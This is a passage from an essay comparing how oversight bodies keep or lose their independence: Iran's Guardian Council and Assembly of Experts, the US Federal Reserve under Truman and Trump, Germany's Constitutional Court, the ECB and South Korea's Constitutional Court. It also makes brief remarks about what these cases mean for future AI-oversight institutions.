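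Reformists read Article 99 more narrowly. In *The most comprehensive interpretation of the supervisory role of the Guardian Council*, Mohabi distinguishes a supervisor who gathers and reports information from one who can intervene and give orders. He argues that checking candidates is the job of the government, which runs elections and holds the police, court and education records. In his view, the Council should step in only when officials have rejected someone unfairly. He adds that Islamic law presumes innocence, so candidates should count as qualified until someone proves otherwise, whereas the Council makes them prove they are fit.

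The constitution's text supports the Council's vetting of presidential candidates much better than its vetting of parliamentary ones. Under Article 110, the Council must confirm the suitability of presidential candidates. No article gives it this power over parliamentary candidates, which suggests that the drafters left it out deliberately. Article 23 also forbids investigating people's beliefs. But no court can rule on these arguments, since only the Council may interpret the constitution. President Hassan Rouhani challenged the Council's role before the 2016 parliamentary election, and Khamenei sided with the Council, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Leader ends debate over council's role in elections*.

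### From registration to appeal

A candidate for parliament goes through several checks, most of which Chisaka sets out in a chart.

1. The candidate registers with the Interior Ministry. The legal criteria, which Brookings lists, include practical commitment to Islam and the Islamic Republic, loyalty to the constitution and to rule by the jurist, and "not having a bad reputation" in the district.
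2. The intelligence ministry, the prosecutor, the police and the civil registry send in what they know.
3. A local executive committee, under a governor who answers to the Interior Ministry, approves or rejects the candidate.
4. The Guardian Council's own committees, first in the district and then in Tehran, re-examine the result and can reverse it.
5. A rejected candidate can ask for another review, but the Guardian Council makes the final decision.

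Terms such as "practical commitment" give the Guardian Council wide discretion, and it has usually refused to give its reasons, even to the candidates. In 1999 the Expediency Council tried to make the Guardian Council explain rejections to candidates in some circumstances, but this had little effect.

Presidential candidates go through fewer steps and have fewer rights. The Council itself decides who may run, and its spokesman said in May 2024 that the law provides no appeal (Iran International, *No Appeals for Iran's Presidential Election Disqualifications*, 2024). The Council also wrote some of the criteria. Its spokesman said in 2021 that it did this after giving up on parliament (Iran International, *Spokesman for the Guardian Council*, 2021).

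The Council also certifies election results, so a candidate it has approved can still be kept out of office. In 2000 it cancelled 726,266 votes in Tehran, a quarter of the city's total. The recount gave one of Tehran's 30 seats to Gholam-Ali Haddad-Adel, a conservative who had been losing. In 2016 the Council disqualified Minoo Khaleghi after she had won a seat in Isfahan. Mohabi argues that the election law gave the Council no power to do this once voting had begun.

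### The record

| Election | Registered | Approved | Approved (%) | Official turnout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, 2000 | 6,856 | about 6,300 | 92 | 67 |
| Parliament, 2004 | about 8,200 | about 5,600 | 68 | 51 |
| Parliament, 2020 | about 16,000 | about 7,100 | 44 | 43 |
| Parliament, 2024 | 24,829 | 15,200 | 61 | 41 |
| President, 2013 | 686 | 8 | 1 | 73 |
| President, 2021 | 592 | 7 | 1 | 49 |
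| President, 2024 | 80 | 6 | 8 | 40, then 50 in the runoff |

The rounded counts are approximate because some candidates withdrew and the Council reinstated others. Encyclopaedia Iranica suggests that the Council rejected so few people in 2000 because Khatami's Interior Ministry resisted. By 2004 this resistance no longer had much effect. The Council rejected 85 of the 165 sitting members who sought re-election that year. Many of the 85 had tried to limit its powers. Conservatives won the election.

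Approval rates are a poor guide to how much choice voters had. Until recently almost anyone could register for a presidential election, so an approval rate of 1 percent is less shocking than it looks. Whom the Council rejected matters more. In 2013 it rejected Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who had been president for eight years and was chairing the Expediency Council. In the 2024 parliamentary election it approved 52 candidates per seat, about twice as many as in 2020, according to figures from the Stimson Center's *Iran's Faustian 2024 Elections*. Turnout still fell to what The Iran Primer calls the lowest since the revolution, and 8 percent of the ballots were spoiled, according to the interior minister.

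The Council's spokesman said economic hardship had reduced turnout in 2021 more than the disqualifications had. He may be partly right, since 73 percent of voters turned out in 2013 even without Rafsanjani on the ballot. But in 2013 they could still vote for Rouhani, a moderate with Rafsanjani's support, and he won. In 2021 the Council rejected the best-known alternatives to Ebrahim Raisi, the hard-line head of the judiciary. Raisi won with 72 percent, and about 13 percent of the ballots were blank or invalid.

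### Does the Leader choose the winner?

The events of 2021 only partly fit opponents' frequent description of the Council as a tool that the Leader uses to pick the winner. Khamenei first endorsed the Council's list, then said publicly that it had wronged some candidates. People took this to mean Ali Larijani, the former speaker, whom the Council had reportedly rejected because his daughter lived in the United States. The Council kept its list. Larijani's brother Sadegh, one of the Council's own clerics, called its decisions "inexcusable" and blamed the security services, according to Iran International's *Ahmadinejad, Larijani Supporters Slam Decision Barring Their Candidates*.

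Khamenei, as Leader, could have overruled the Council in 2021. According to The National, he ordered it to reinstate two presidential candidates in 2005, and it obeyed. The Council's choices stood in 2021 because he gave no such order. Perhaps his criticism was only meant to calm voters, or perhaps he was content to let the security services get the result they wanted.

The 2024 election suggests that the Council does not simply install the Leader's favorite. After Raisi died in a helicopter crash, the Council approved five conservatives and one reformist, Masoud Pezeshkian, a former health minister whom it had rejected in 2021. Pezeshkian won the runoff against Saeed Jalili, a hard-liner, by about 54 percent to 44, and the Council confirmed the result two days later.

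In *The Practical Dimensions of the Electoral Process in Iranian Politics*, published by a Saudi-based institute, Abo El-Kasem thinks the authorities included a reformist to make the race look competitive and bring voters back. If so, the plan failed at first, because first-round turnout was the lowest ever in an Iranian presidential election. The Council may also have expected Pezeshkian to lose, or found him acceptable because he had promised to follow the Leader's general policies. The outcome fits all three explanations.

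A weaker claim about control fits the 2024 election better, namely that the Council decides how far from the Leader's position a president may stand and voters choose within those limits. The Leader could also tolerate Pezeshkian's victory, because an Iranian president does not command the armed forces and has no say in who sits on the Council. An occasional defeat for the Leader's side makes the Council more useful to him, as with the captured courts that Landau and Dixon describe.

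### Nobody had to seize it

The original design of Iran's Guardian Council let the Leader appoint half the members directly and gave him a strong influence over the choice of the rest, and later changes mostly added to his powers. Nobody had to rewrite the rules for choosing members, as Hungary's governing party did for judges, or break them, as Poland's did. Critics may be right that the 1991 interpretation distorted the constitution, but the members who adopted it had been chosen according to the rules.

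The Council has been more insulated from elected politicians than almost any court. Reformists won the presidency in 1997 and 2001 and parliament in 2000, but still could not change the Council's majority. They tried in August 2001, when parliament refused to elect the judiciary's nominees for vacant lawyers' seats. Under Article 121, a president takes the oath in the presence of the Council's members, so Khamenei postponed the start of Khatami's second term until the seats were full. The Expediency Council then changed the voting rule so that a nominee could win without a majority. Two nominees took their seats, although most deputies had cast blank ballots.

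The Council has no such protection from the Leader, who can replace its clerics at any time. He has political interests of his own, whereas drafters who shield a body from elected politicians tend to assume that whoever still has power over it is neutral. Khomeini's appointees did resist him on questions of Islamic law in the 1980s, but they have been less independent in vetting candidates. Chisaka found that over three decades the Council expanded its exclusions from liberals to the Islamic Left and then to reformists, as each group came to be seen as a challenge to the Leader's authority.

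The war of 2026 tested how the Council would fare without Ali Khamenei, who had appointed its clerics. On March 1, the day after his death, one of those clerics, Alireza Arafi, joined the president and the head of the judiciary on a temporary leadership council, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's Arafi named to temporary leadership council following Khamenei's death* (2026). Article 111 reserves one of the three places for a Guardian Council cleric, whom the Expediency Council selects. Oddly, the article required the three men to get the consent of three-quarters of the Expediency Council to replace a military commander, but apparently not to replace the Guardian Council's clerics.

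About a week later these powers passed to Mojtaba Khamenei. By December, according to *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026), he was consolidating his position with the help of hard-liners close to him. Under the existing rules, the new Leader can replace all six clerics and the head of the judiciary before the next parliamentary election, which is due in 2028.

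## Overseers vetted by the system they oversee: Iran's Assembly of Experts

The Assembly of Experts is the only body that can dismiss Iran's Supreme Leader. Voters elect its 88 clerics for eight-year terms, and under Article 107 of the constitution the clerics choose the Leader. Article 109 requires him to have enough learning to issue religious rulings, as well as piety, political judgment and the ability to lead. Under Article 111, the Assembly must dismiss a Leader who loses one of these qualities, turns out never to have had it, or can no longer do the job. On paper this power is broad, since a lack of political judgment could cover almost any serious mistake.

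### How the circle closed

The Guardian Council's six clerics, whom the Leader appoints, decide who may stand for the Assembly, which gives the Leader strong indirect influence over the people who judge him. The constitution does not require this arrangement. Under Article 108, the clerics on the first Guardian Council wrote the rules for the first Assembly, and the Assembly makes all later changes. At first, well-known seminary teachers could vouch for a candidate's learning. In July 1990 the Assembly gave that judgment to the Guardian Council's clerics and exempted anyone whose learning the Leader had already endorsed. The Assembly could still reverse this by changing its own rules.

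A new Leader inherits an Assembly that he had no part in vetting, so he should be most exposed to dismissal in his first years. This period was short for Ali Khamenei, who became Leader in June 1989. The Assembly changed the vetting rule 13 months later, and the first election under the new rule took place in October 1990. Mojtaba Khamenei inherited the Assembly elected in 2024, which his father's appointees had vetted. He has time to replace those appointees before the next election, due in 2032.

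Defenders of the system argue that people who judge a jurist's learning need some learning themselves, and that ordinary voters cannot test for it. This is a good reason to have an exam, but not to let the Leader's appointees grade it, since many other seminary teachers could do so.

### The exam and the elections

Candidates must show that they can derive rulings from religious sources and recognize a jurist fit to lead. The Guardian Council may test them in writing and in an interview.

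In 2016 about 800 people registered for the Assembly election and the Council approved 166, fewer than two per seat. It rejected Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder, because it could not establish his religious learning. He had not taken the written exam, but senior clerics had vouched for him, which would have helped under the original rules.

Voters still used the choice they had, and hard-liners suffered a humiliating defeat in Tehran. Candidates backed by Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani and Hassan Rouhani, the leading moderates, took 15 of the city's 16 seats, although several of these candidates were conservatives. The Assembly's chair, Mohammad Yazdi, lost his seat, and Ahmad Jannati, the Guardian Council's secretary, came sixteenth and barely kept his. But the majority in the Assembly did not change, and three months later the new Assembly elected Jannati as its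 chair.

In 2024 the Council approved 144 of 510 candidates, or 1.6 for each seat. It rejected Rouhani, who had sat in the Assembly for more than two decades and served two terms as president during that time. He had passed the vetting before, so a lack of religious learning is an unlikely reason. The Council gave no explanation at first, but Rouhani later said it had accused him of insulting the judiciary and the Council itself, and had objected to his political judgment. If his account is right, the Council treated criticism of the vetting system as grounds for disqualification, much as it had with a left-wing party in the 1990s.

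### What supervision has meant

The Assembly's rules create an investigation committee, often called the Article 111 committee, which checks whether the Leader still meets the constitution's conditions. Close relatives of the Leader may not serve on it, and its findings are secret. The full Assembly usually meets twice a year behind closed doors, and its members have often met the Leader afterwards to hear him give a speech.

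Members have disagreed about how far the Assembly's supervision extends. In late 2015 Rafsanjani argued that it should also look at the institutions under the Leader's control, which include the armed forces and large foundations. Sadegh Larijani, then head of the judiciary and a member of the Assembly, answered that the constitution never mentions supervising the Leader, and that the Assembly may only determine whether he still has the required qualities. The text of Article 111 supports Larijani's reading, but it is hard to see how members could tell whether a Leader is still just and prudent without examining what he does.

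Open criticism from within the Assembly has been rare and has put members' positions at risk. After the disputed presidential election of 2009, Ali Mohammad Dastgheib, a member from Shiraz, called for an emergency session, and some of his colleagues called for his removal. Rafsanjani, the Assembly's chair, had expressed sympathy for the protesters. He gave up the post in 2011 when hard-liners united behind another cleric.

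Critics outside the Assembly fared worse. In 1997, Hossein Ali Montazeri, a senior cleric and once Khomeini's designated successor, publicly questioned Ali Khamenei's religious qualifications, which the Assembly must consider under Article 111. This led to his house arrest (Phenomenal World, 2026).

The Assembly has never dismissed a Leader. Its defenders can say that an unused power may still deter him, and that members may have corrected him in private. If so, we would expect a Leader to have dropped a policy or an appointee after the Assembly objected. The public record contains no clear example from Ali Khamenei's 36 years in office.

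### 1989: choosing first and changing the rule afterward

Ruhollah Khomeini died on the night of June 3, 1989, and the Assembly met the next day. The constitution then required the Leader to be a *marja*, one of the few jurists of the highest rank, whose rulings other believers follow. Ali Khamenei, the president, was a mid-ranking cleric. Khomeini had written in April that the Leader need not be a *marja*, and a committee was already revising the constitution, but voters had not yet approved the change.

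The members first rejected the idea of a leadership council. Rafsanjani told them that Khomeini had privately named Khamenei as a suitable successor, and 60 of the 74 members present voted for him.

Video of the session that surfaced in January 2018 shows Khamenei objecting to his own selection. He says that his leadership would be a formality, that it faces constitutional difficulties, and that many in the room would not accept his word as a Leader's. The video also shows the members treating the appointment as temporary until the referendum on the revised constitution. The public had not known that the appointment was temporary.

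Voters approved the revision in July, and the Assembly confirmed Khamenei in August. By then he had held the office for two months, and rejecting him would have meant removing a sitting Leader, so the temporary appointment had largely settled the permanent one. Defenders say the Assembly's second vote corrected any defect in the first, and formally they may be right.

### 2026: three kinds of evidence

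The official account of Mojtaba Khamenei's selection is short. In *electing and introducing Ayatollah Seyed Mojtaba Khamenei as the third Supreme Leader* (2026), published by Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Assembly says that it "did not hesitate for a moment" despite the war and the bombing of its offices, and that it chose him on March 8 after extensive deliberation. The ministry translates the result as an "absolute majority", and Ahram Online's *Iran's Assembly of Experts announces Mojtaba Khamenei as new supreme leader* (2026) translates it as a "decisive vote". Neither gives a count. Oddly, the statement cites Article 108, which lets the Assembly make its own rules, instead of Article 107, which gives it the power to choose the leader, possibly because members had to relax their procedures in wartime.

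Individual members have since said much more. Isfahani (2026) compiled their accounts in *ویدیوی تازه محل انتخاب مجتبی خامنه‌ای را فاش کرد* for Iran International, an exile broadcaster hostile to the government. According to Mostafa Hasnati, members first handed in their votes one by one in sealed envelopes. They then asked in writing to meet in person, "even if we are torn to pieces", because they feared the envelopes would cast doubt on the result. They tried to gather at the main shrine in Qom but called it off when fighter jets flew over.

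Meeting was dangerous. Strikes hit the Assembly's building in Tehran on March 2 and its secretariat in Qom on March 3, and the secretariat reported that three employees had died. On March 8, drivers took one member along different routes for up to two hours before bringing him to the meeting. Another said the members spent at most 40 to 45 minutes at the site. That left little time for debate, though they may have discussed the candidates earlier in the week.

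Iranian state media released a 53-second video of the announcement on November 22. Isfahani matched the sandbags, table and seats to photographs of a hall at a war museum in Qom. A journalist has called the first four seconds fake because three of the four people in the frame are motionless and only the fourth man's lips move. Those seconds look like an animated photograph, but that doesn't discredit the rest of the footage.

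Press and exile reports add claims that the officials left out. RFE/RL's *Iran Sends Message Of 'Defiance' By Picking Mojtaba Khamenei* reported that a second session was needed because members had challenged the first, held online, on procedural grounds. It also described the Assembly as meeting remotely, but the members' accounts and the video show that the deciding session took place in person. Iran International's *Iran announces Khamenei’s son Mojtaba as country's new supreme leader* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that some members had threatened to oppose the choice openly because the Assembly had not followed its own procedures. Hasnati's account of an abandoned first ballot now gives these reports of a procedural dispute some support from inside the Assembly.

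The same two outlets reported that the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the Islamic system, pressed members to choose Mojtaba Khamenei. That claim still rests on unnamed sources. Haberler's *Haydari, Uzmanlar Meclisi'nin Mücteba'yı istişare etmeden devrim lideri seçtiğini söyledi* (2026) reports that a member, Mohsen Heidari, contradicted it in September, saying the Assembly had consulted no institution. The Guards publicly supported the choice once it was announced, which is consistent with both accounts.

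| | 1989 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the Leader's death to the choice | Less than a day | Eight days |
| Members present | 74 | 59, according to two members |
| Votes for the winner | 60 (81%) | 49 (83%), according to one member |
| Main objection | He lacked the rank the constitution required | He was the last Leader's son |
| How details became public | A video, after 28 years | Members' interviews, within hours and later that year |

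### Fifty-nine members in a hall

A valid choice requires two-thirds of the members to be present, according to Iran International's *Cleric says some Assembly members not informed of meeting* (2026). Two-thirds of the Assembly's 88 seats is 58.7, so the attendance of 59 was just enough. If the rule counts only the 84 members in office at the time, the minimum was 56, three fewer than attended.

Heidari told state television that some members were in Qom but missed the session because they had not heard about it. The city was under air attack, so this may have been an accident, and telling fewer people where the meeting was may have saved lives. Nothing proves that the organizers left out opponents. But the 25 absent members could have affected the result. If all of them had come and voted against Mojtaba Khamenei, his 49 votes would have been 58 percent of the total, a majority but less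 than the two-thirds that the announcer in the video reported.

His supporters had reasons for the choice. RFE/RL described him as having spent two decades at the center of his father's office, coordinating between the clergy and the Guards, so the people running the war would already know him. Gambrell, Metz and colleagues (2026) reported in *Iran’s Assembly of Experts picks 56-year-old Mojtaba Khamenei as next Supreme Leader* that Ali Larijani, then the country's top security official, said Mojtaba Khamenei had been trained by his father and could "handle this situation". He was a mid-ranking cleric, and state media began calling him an ayatollah only after his appointment, but the revised constitution no longer required the highest clerical rank.

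Another reason, Heidari said, was that the elder Khamenei had wanted a successor "hated by the enemy", according to The Times of Israel's *Unconfirmed video shows Iranians shouting 'Death to Mojtaba'*. He noted that even the "Great Satan", the United States, had mentioned the chosen man's name. President Donald Trump had called Mojtaba Khamenei unacceptable a few days earlier. Article 109 does not include such hostility among a Leader's qualifications, but Trump's attempt to veto Mojtaba Khamenei seems to have helped him.

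Iran's constitution had reduced the need to name a successor quickly by giving a temporary leadership council most of the Leader's powers. Israel had also threatened to kill any successor, and clerics delayed naming the new Leader for that reason, according to officials cited by The New York Times and relayed by The Media Line. But a country at war has an interest in a settled chain of command.

An attack on the overseers of a protective superintelligence could create the same problem. The survivors would have to choose replacements quickly, and the people who ran their transport and communications could influence the result by deciding whom to reach first. A caretaker council helps only if the overseers let it govern until everyone entitled to vote can do so.

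### A Leader whom few people have met

Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since his selection. In late August, *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) described him as badly wounded in the February airstrikes and still "entirely unseen and unheard" by Iranians. An Iranian news agency had released a video that month of him speaking to a small group, but did not say when or where it was filmed, according to *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (Xinhua, 2026).

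Officials insist he is in charge. Heidari said that rescuers had pulled him from the rubble of a bombed hospital and that he was now in good health. In October the judiciary reported that its chief had met him (Israel National News, *Iran reports meeting with Mojtaba Khamenei amid questions over his whereabouts*, 2026). In early December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the Leader stays out of sight for security reasons but receives reports, gives instructions and has full control. Araghchi admitted that he had not yet met the Leader in person (Kommersant, *Власти Ирана объяснили, почему Хаменеи не появляется на публике*, 2026). Television presenters read out the Leader's messages.

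Outside accounts differ on how much he decides, perhaps because his role changed during the year. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures had led decision-making since his father's death, and that his power was unclear. By December, as Azizi reported, he was consolidating his position.

Under Article 111, the Assembly is supposed to resolve this kind of doubt. It could send a few members to see the Leader and publish what they found without disclosing where he was. It may have checked in secret. Publicly, it has acted more like a subordinate. In July it endorsed the Leader's call for revenge, according to *Iran’s top clerical body endorses Leader’s call for revenge* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. In August its presiding board said that any step to secure the people's rights must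 stay within his directives, according to *مجلس خبراء القيادة* (2026) from Al-Alam, another state outlet.

Some clerics evidently think the Assembly's chair is still worth having. Mohammad Ali Movahedi Kermani has held the post since 2024 and is in poor health. In September the Iranian news site Entekhab, citing unnamed sources, reported a contest to replace him and named three contenders: Ahmad Alamolhoda, the Friday prayer leader of Mashhad; Alireza Arafi, who had served on the temporary leadership council; and Mahmoud Rajabi, who heads a conservative religious institute in Qom. Gooya News' *خیز علم‌الهدی برای ریاست مجلس خبرگان* (2026) republished the report.

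Alamolhoda is also the Leader's representative in his province, and Arafi sits on the Guardian Council. The Leader can dismiss both men from those posts, so if either won, the Assembly, which can dismiss the Leader, would have a chairman who depended on the Leader for his other post. As a Guardian Council cleric, Arafi would also help decide who may stand for the Assembly in 2032.

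## Bodies that kept their independence, and what protected them

The US Federal Reserve, Germany's Constitutional Court, the European Central Bank and South Korea's Constitutional Court have so far kept the independence that similar bodies in Turkey, Hungary and Poland lost. Of these four, only the Federal Reserve and South Korea's court faced a determined attack.

### The Fed refuses the Treasury, 1951

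In 1942 the Fed agreed to help pay for the war by keeping interest rates on government debt low, with a ceiling of 2.5 percent on long-term bonds. To hold such a ceiling, a central bank must buy every bond that investors want to sell at that rate, and it pays with new money. The Fed therefore could not fight inflation while the ceiling lasted.

President Harry Truman wanted to keep the ceiling after 1945. He had a large debt to finance, and soon a war in Korea as well, and he remembered that buyers of First World War bonds had lost money when bond prices fell. But by early 1951 consumer prices were rising at an annual rate of about 20 percent.

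On January 31 Truman called the Fed's whole interest-rate committee to the White House. His press office then announced that the members had promised to support the price of government bonds, though they had made no such promise. Marriner Eccles, a governor whom Truman had declined to reappoint as chair, gave newspapers the committee's confidential record of the meeting. Allan Sproul, who led the resistance with him, was president of the New York regional bank and did not owe his job to any politician. In March the Treasury gave in, and the two sides announced an "accord" in a single sentence.

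Congress had changed no law, and no court had taken part. The Fed's chair resigned within weeks, giving Truman a chance to reverse the result. He chose William McChesney Martin, the Treasury official who had negotiated the accord, but Martin defended the Fed's freedom for most of the next 19 years. His successor, Arthur Burns, eased monetary policy for Nixon in 1971 under the same statute.

### Cook and Powell

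In 2025 President Donald Trump wanted much lower interest rates and repeatedly attacked the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell. On April 21 US share prices fell by more than 2 percent after one of these attacks, though investors were also worried about tariffs. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell.

In August the head of the federal housing agency accused another governor, Lisa Cook, of mortgage fraud. In 2021, before joining the Fed, she had taken out a mortgage in Michigan and, two weeks later, another in Georgia. According to the accusation, she promised in each agreement to make that property her main home for a year, which can earn a borrower a lower rate. Cook denies wrongdoing. Five days after the accusation became public, Trump announced that he had dismissed her. He was the first president in the Fed's 111-year history to try to dismiss a governor.

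Trump had appointed two of the seven governors and was filling a third seat, so Cook's seat would have given his appointees a majority. Staggered terms are meant to make a president wait about eight years for that majority. A majority of the governors can also refuse to reappoint the presidents of the regional banks, who hold five of the 12 votes on interest rates.

Cook sued, and 12 days later a district judge ordered the Fed to let her keep working.

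In January 2026 Powell revealed that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation of him. According to the ABA Journal, he was accused of misleading Congress in testimony about renovations to the Fed's buildings. Powell denied it and said he was being investigated because the Fed had not followed the president's wishes on interest rates. Trump said he knew nothing about the investigation.

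Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, then said he would oppose every nominee to the Fed until the matter was settled. His party had a majority of only two on the committee that considers nominees, so his vote could produce a tie. The department closed the investigation in April. Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor whom Trump had nominated, succeeded Powell as chair. Replacing Powell was an ordinary use of the president's powers, since a chair's term lasts four years.

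### Two rulings on one day

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided two cases about the president's power to dismiss officials. The first concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law. President Trump had dismissed its two Democratic commissioners without claiming misconduct, although the statute required cause for dismissal. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) struck down that requirement by six votes to three and overruled a unanimous 1935 decision that had upheld it.

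Chief Justice John Roberts based the ruling on accountability. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, and the FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules and seeks penalties that can reach billions of dollars. Voters cannot dismiss a commissioner, so if the president can't either, no nationally elected official is responsible for what commissioners do. Roberts added that officials freed from the president often end up deferring to Congress instead. He also argued that if Congress could protect FTC commissioners, it could do the same for the environmental agency or most of the Justice Department.

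Supporters of the ruling also point to people whom such agencies have treated badly. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* describes a small company that the Consumer Product Safety Commission pursued for four years. The company won before the agency's own judge. The agency then cancelled the judge's ruling so that later defendants could not use it, and dropped the case.

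Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, answered that the constitution doesn't mention a power to dismiss officials at will, and that Congress had been creating protected commissions since 1887 with presidents' consent. She also argued that the other safeguards fail without protection from removal. The law requires both parties to have seats on the FTC, but a president can dismiss everyone from the other party. By the day of the ruling, only two of the five seats were filled, both by Republicans.

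But in the second ruling, *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to leave Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. Roberts, again writing for the majority, rejected the government's claim that only the president may judge what counts as cause.

- Courts can review the president's reason, which has to meet a "substantial threshold". It depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work.
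- Before dismissing a governor, the president must explain the evidence and give the governor a way to respond and a deadline. An exchange of letters may be enough.
- Judges can keep a governor in office until they have decided the case.

The last rule may matter most in practice. Without it, a president could dismiss a governor for no reason, appoint a replacement and at worst have to pay the governor's lost salary years later.

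The ruling was narrow in other ways. The majority did not accept Cook's argument that conduct before she took office could never justify removal. It also did not decide whether she had committed fraud, since the court record did not include the mortgage documents. According to a footnote, the president may try again to remove her after giving her proper notice.

### How the Court set the Fed apart

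Roberts gave three reasons for treating the Fed differently from the FTC. First, Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and kept both largely out of the president's control. Private shareholders chose 20 of the 1816 bank's 25 directors. Second, the Fed sets its own budget, and commercial banks own its regional banks. Third, he argued that monetary policy suffers if people even suspect that politicians control it.

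Justice Clarence Thomas disputed the comparison with the early banks. They could not regulate anyone, he wrote, whereas the Fed's board can fine a bank up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules. He argued that if using such powers makes the FTC part of the executive, it should do the same to the Fed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority against the FTC commissioner, asked, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" Sotomayor, from the other side, also questioned the carveout. If the founders knew that some work needs protection from politics, she saw no reason to limit the lesson to money.

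The critics have the stronger argument. The second of those early banks is also an awkward precedent, because President Andrew Jackson campaigned against its independence, vetoed its new charter in 1832 and easily won re-election. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* adds that Congress designed the Fed through political bargaining, not as a tribute to the early banks.

Fear of a financial crisis may explain the exception better. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that leaving the Fed's status in doubt could cause turmoil in the American and world economies, and that he would not take that risk. When the Court first hinted at the exception in 2025, Fortune suggested that it was probably trying to keep stock and bond markets from falling.

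Only Roberts and Kavanaugh joined both majorities. The Fed's position is safer than that suggests, because the government did not ask the Court to strike down the governors' protection, and only Thomas wrote that it was unconstitutional.

Under the rulings, Congress probably could not give for-cause protection to the heads of a new agency with power to inspect AI developers and punish them. Putting that agency inside the Fed might not help, since Roberts declined to say that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

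### The second attempt

In early August 2026 the White House demanded that Cook respond to the same accusation, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook after Supreme Court* (2026). In October Trump set up a committee to investigate her and wrote that she "shall" attend a hearing at the White House on November 5, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026). The White House later moved the hearing to December 14. Formally, the committee and hearing are more than Roberts required. They also have a precedent, since President William Howard Taft set up a committee of inquiry before dismissing two customs officials.

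Cook will not attend the White House hearing. Her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased", as PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026) reported. In November they said it was committed to a predetermined outcome, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). If Trump dismisses her again, judges will have to decide whether the accusation shows that she is unfit for the job or is only a pretext for opening her seat. Cook says it is a pretext, and in a statement quoted in Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026), she said Trump wanted her out because she "refused to bow to political pressure".

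### Germany: protecting a court in advance

German politicians have tried to protect their Constitutional Court before anyone attacks it. Electing any of its 16 judges takes a two-thirds majority, so the main parties have long shared out the seats by informal agreement.

Until 2024, however, most of the rules about the court were in an ordinary law that a bare majority could change. After watching Hungary and Poland, the main parties decided to write the basic rules into the constitution. The Bundestag, the lower house, approved the change by 600 votes to 69 in December 2024, and the upper house agreed. The constitution now fixes the number of judges, their single 12-year terms and their retirement age of 68. It also keeps judges at work until their successors take office, so a government cannot weaken the court by leaving seats empty. Changing any of these rules requires a two-thirds majority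 in both chambers.

The parties left the rule they depend on most, the two-thirds majority for electing judges, in ordinary law, where a bare majority could abolish it. They kept it out of the constitution because a party with just over a third of the seats can block every election that requires two-thirds, and could then also have blocked any attempt to remove the requirement. The amendment instead allows one chamber to fill a seat if the other fails to do so for too long. That remedy does not work if the same party can also block the upper house, where 24 of the 69 votes are enough to block an election.

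In the February 2025 election the far-right AfD won 152 of the Bundestag's 630 seats and the Left party won 64. Together they now hold more than a third, so if every member votes, the other parties cannot elect a judge without help from one of them. But the first failure came from a dispute within the governing coalition. In July 2025 the Bundestag called off an election of three judges because many conservatives would not support a candidate whom their Social Democratic partners had nominated. She withdrew, and the Bundestag filled the seats in September.

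### The European Central Bank: a mandate almost nobody can change

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. The EU's treaties set its main goal, stable prices, and ban it from lending to governments. Changing either provision requires the agreement of all 27 member states, so no European government can widen the bank's mandate through an ordinary law, as Argentina did with its central bank.

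The power to appoint is divided too. EU leaders choose the six members of the bank's executive board for single eight-year terms, and each euro country appoints the head of its own central bank, who also sits on the ECB's governing council. Capturing the council would take cooperation among many governments that often want different things.

A single government can still try to remove its own central bank governor. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption agency barred Ilmārs Rimšēvičs from his post on suspicion of bribery. He and the ECB took the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which annulled the ban in 2019 because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence. That was a stricter test than the US Supreme Court set in Cook's case, where the president only had to hear her before removing her. But a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery in 2023. Rules that protect governors from invented charges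 will sometimes also keep a corrupt one in office longer.

A mandate that politicians cannot change also gives the bank a lot of discretion. The treaties don't define stable prices, so the ECB chose its own target of 2 percent. Since 2015 it has bought government bonds worth trillions of euros from investors, and its critics consider this a way around the ban on lending to governments. If they are right, correcting the bank by treaty would require every member state to agree, including those that benefit from the purchases.

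### South Korea: a court with empty seats

On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, accusing the opposition of paralyzing the state. Parliament voted against it within hours and impeached him 11 days later. The Constitutional Court then had to decide whether to remove him, which takes six votes.

The president, parliament and the chief justice each choose three of the court's nine judges, and the president formally appoints them all. Parliament's three seats had been empty since October because the parties could not agree on how to divide them. By law the court needed seven judges to hear a case, but the judges had already suspended that rule so that the remaining six could work. Poland's Tribunal had also set aside a quorum rule that would have stopped its work. Removing Yoon still required six votes, so any one of the six judges could have kept him in office.

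Parliament elected three people, but the acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint them until the parties reached a deal, arguing that a caretaker should not make such a decision alone. Parliament impeached him too. His replacement appointed two of the three but held back the last, even after the court ruled in February 2025 that this violated parliament's rights. Withholding the appointment kept that one seat empty, much as Poland's president had kept judges off the court by refusing to swear them in.

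On April 4, 2025, all eight sitting judges voted to remove Yoon, including one he had appointed. He left the official residence a week later. Han, whom the court had by then reinstated, tried to fill two of the president's seats on the court that were about to become vacant. The judges suspended those appointments too, leaving the choice to the president elected in June.

### Four explanations

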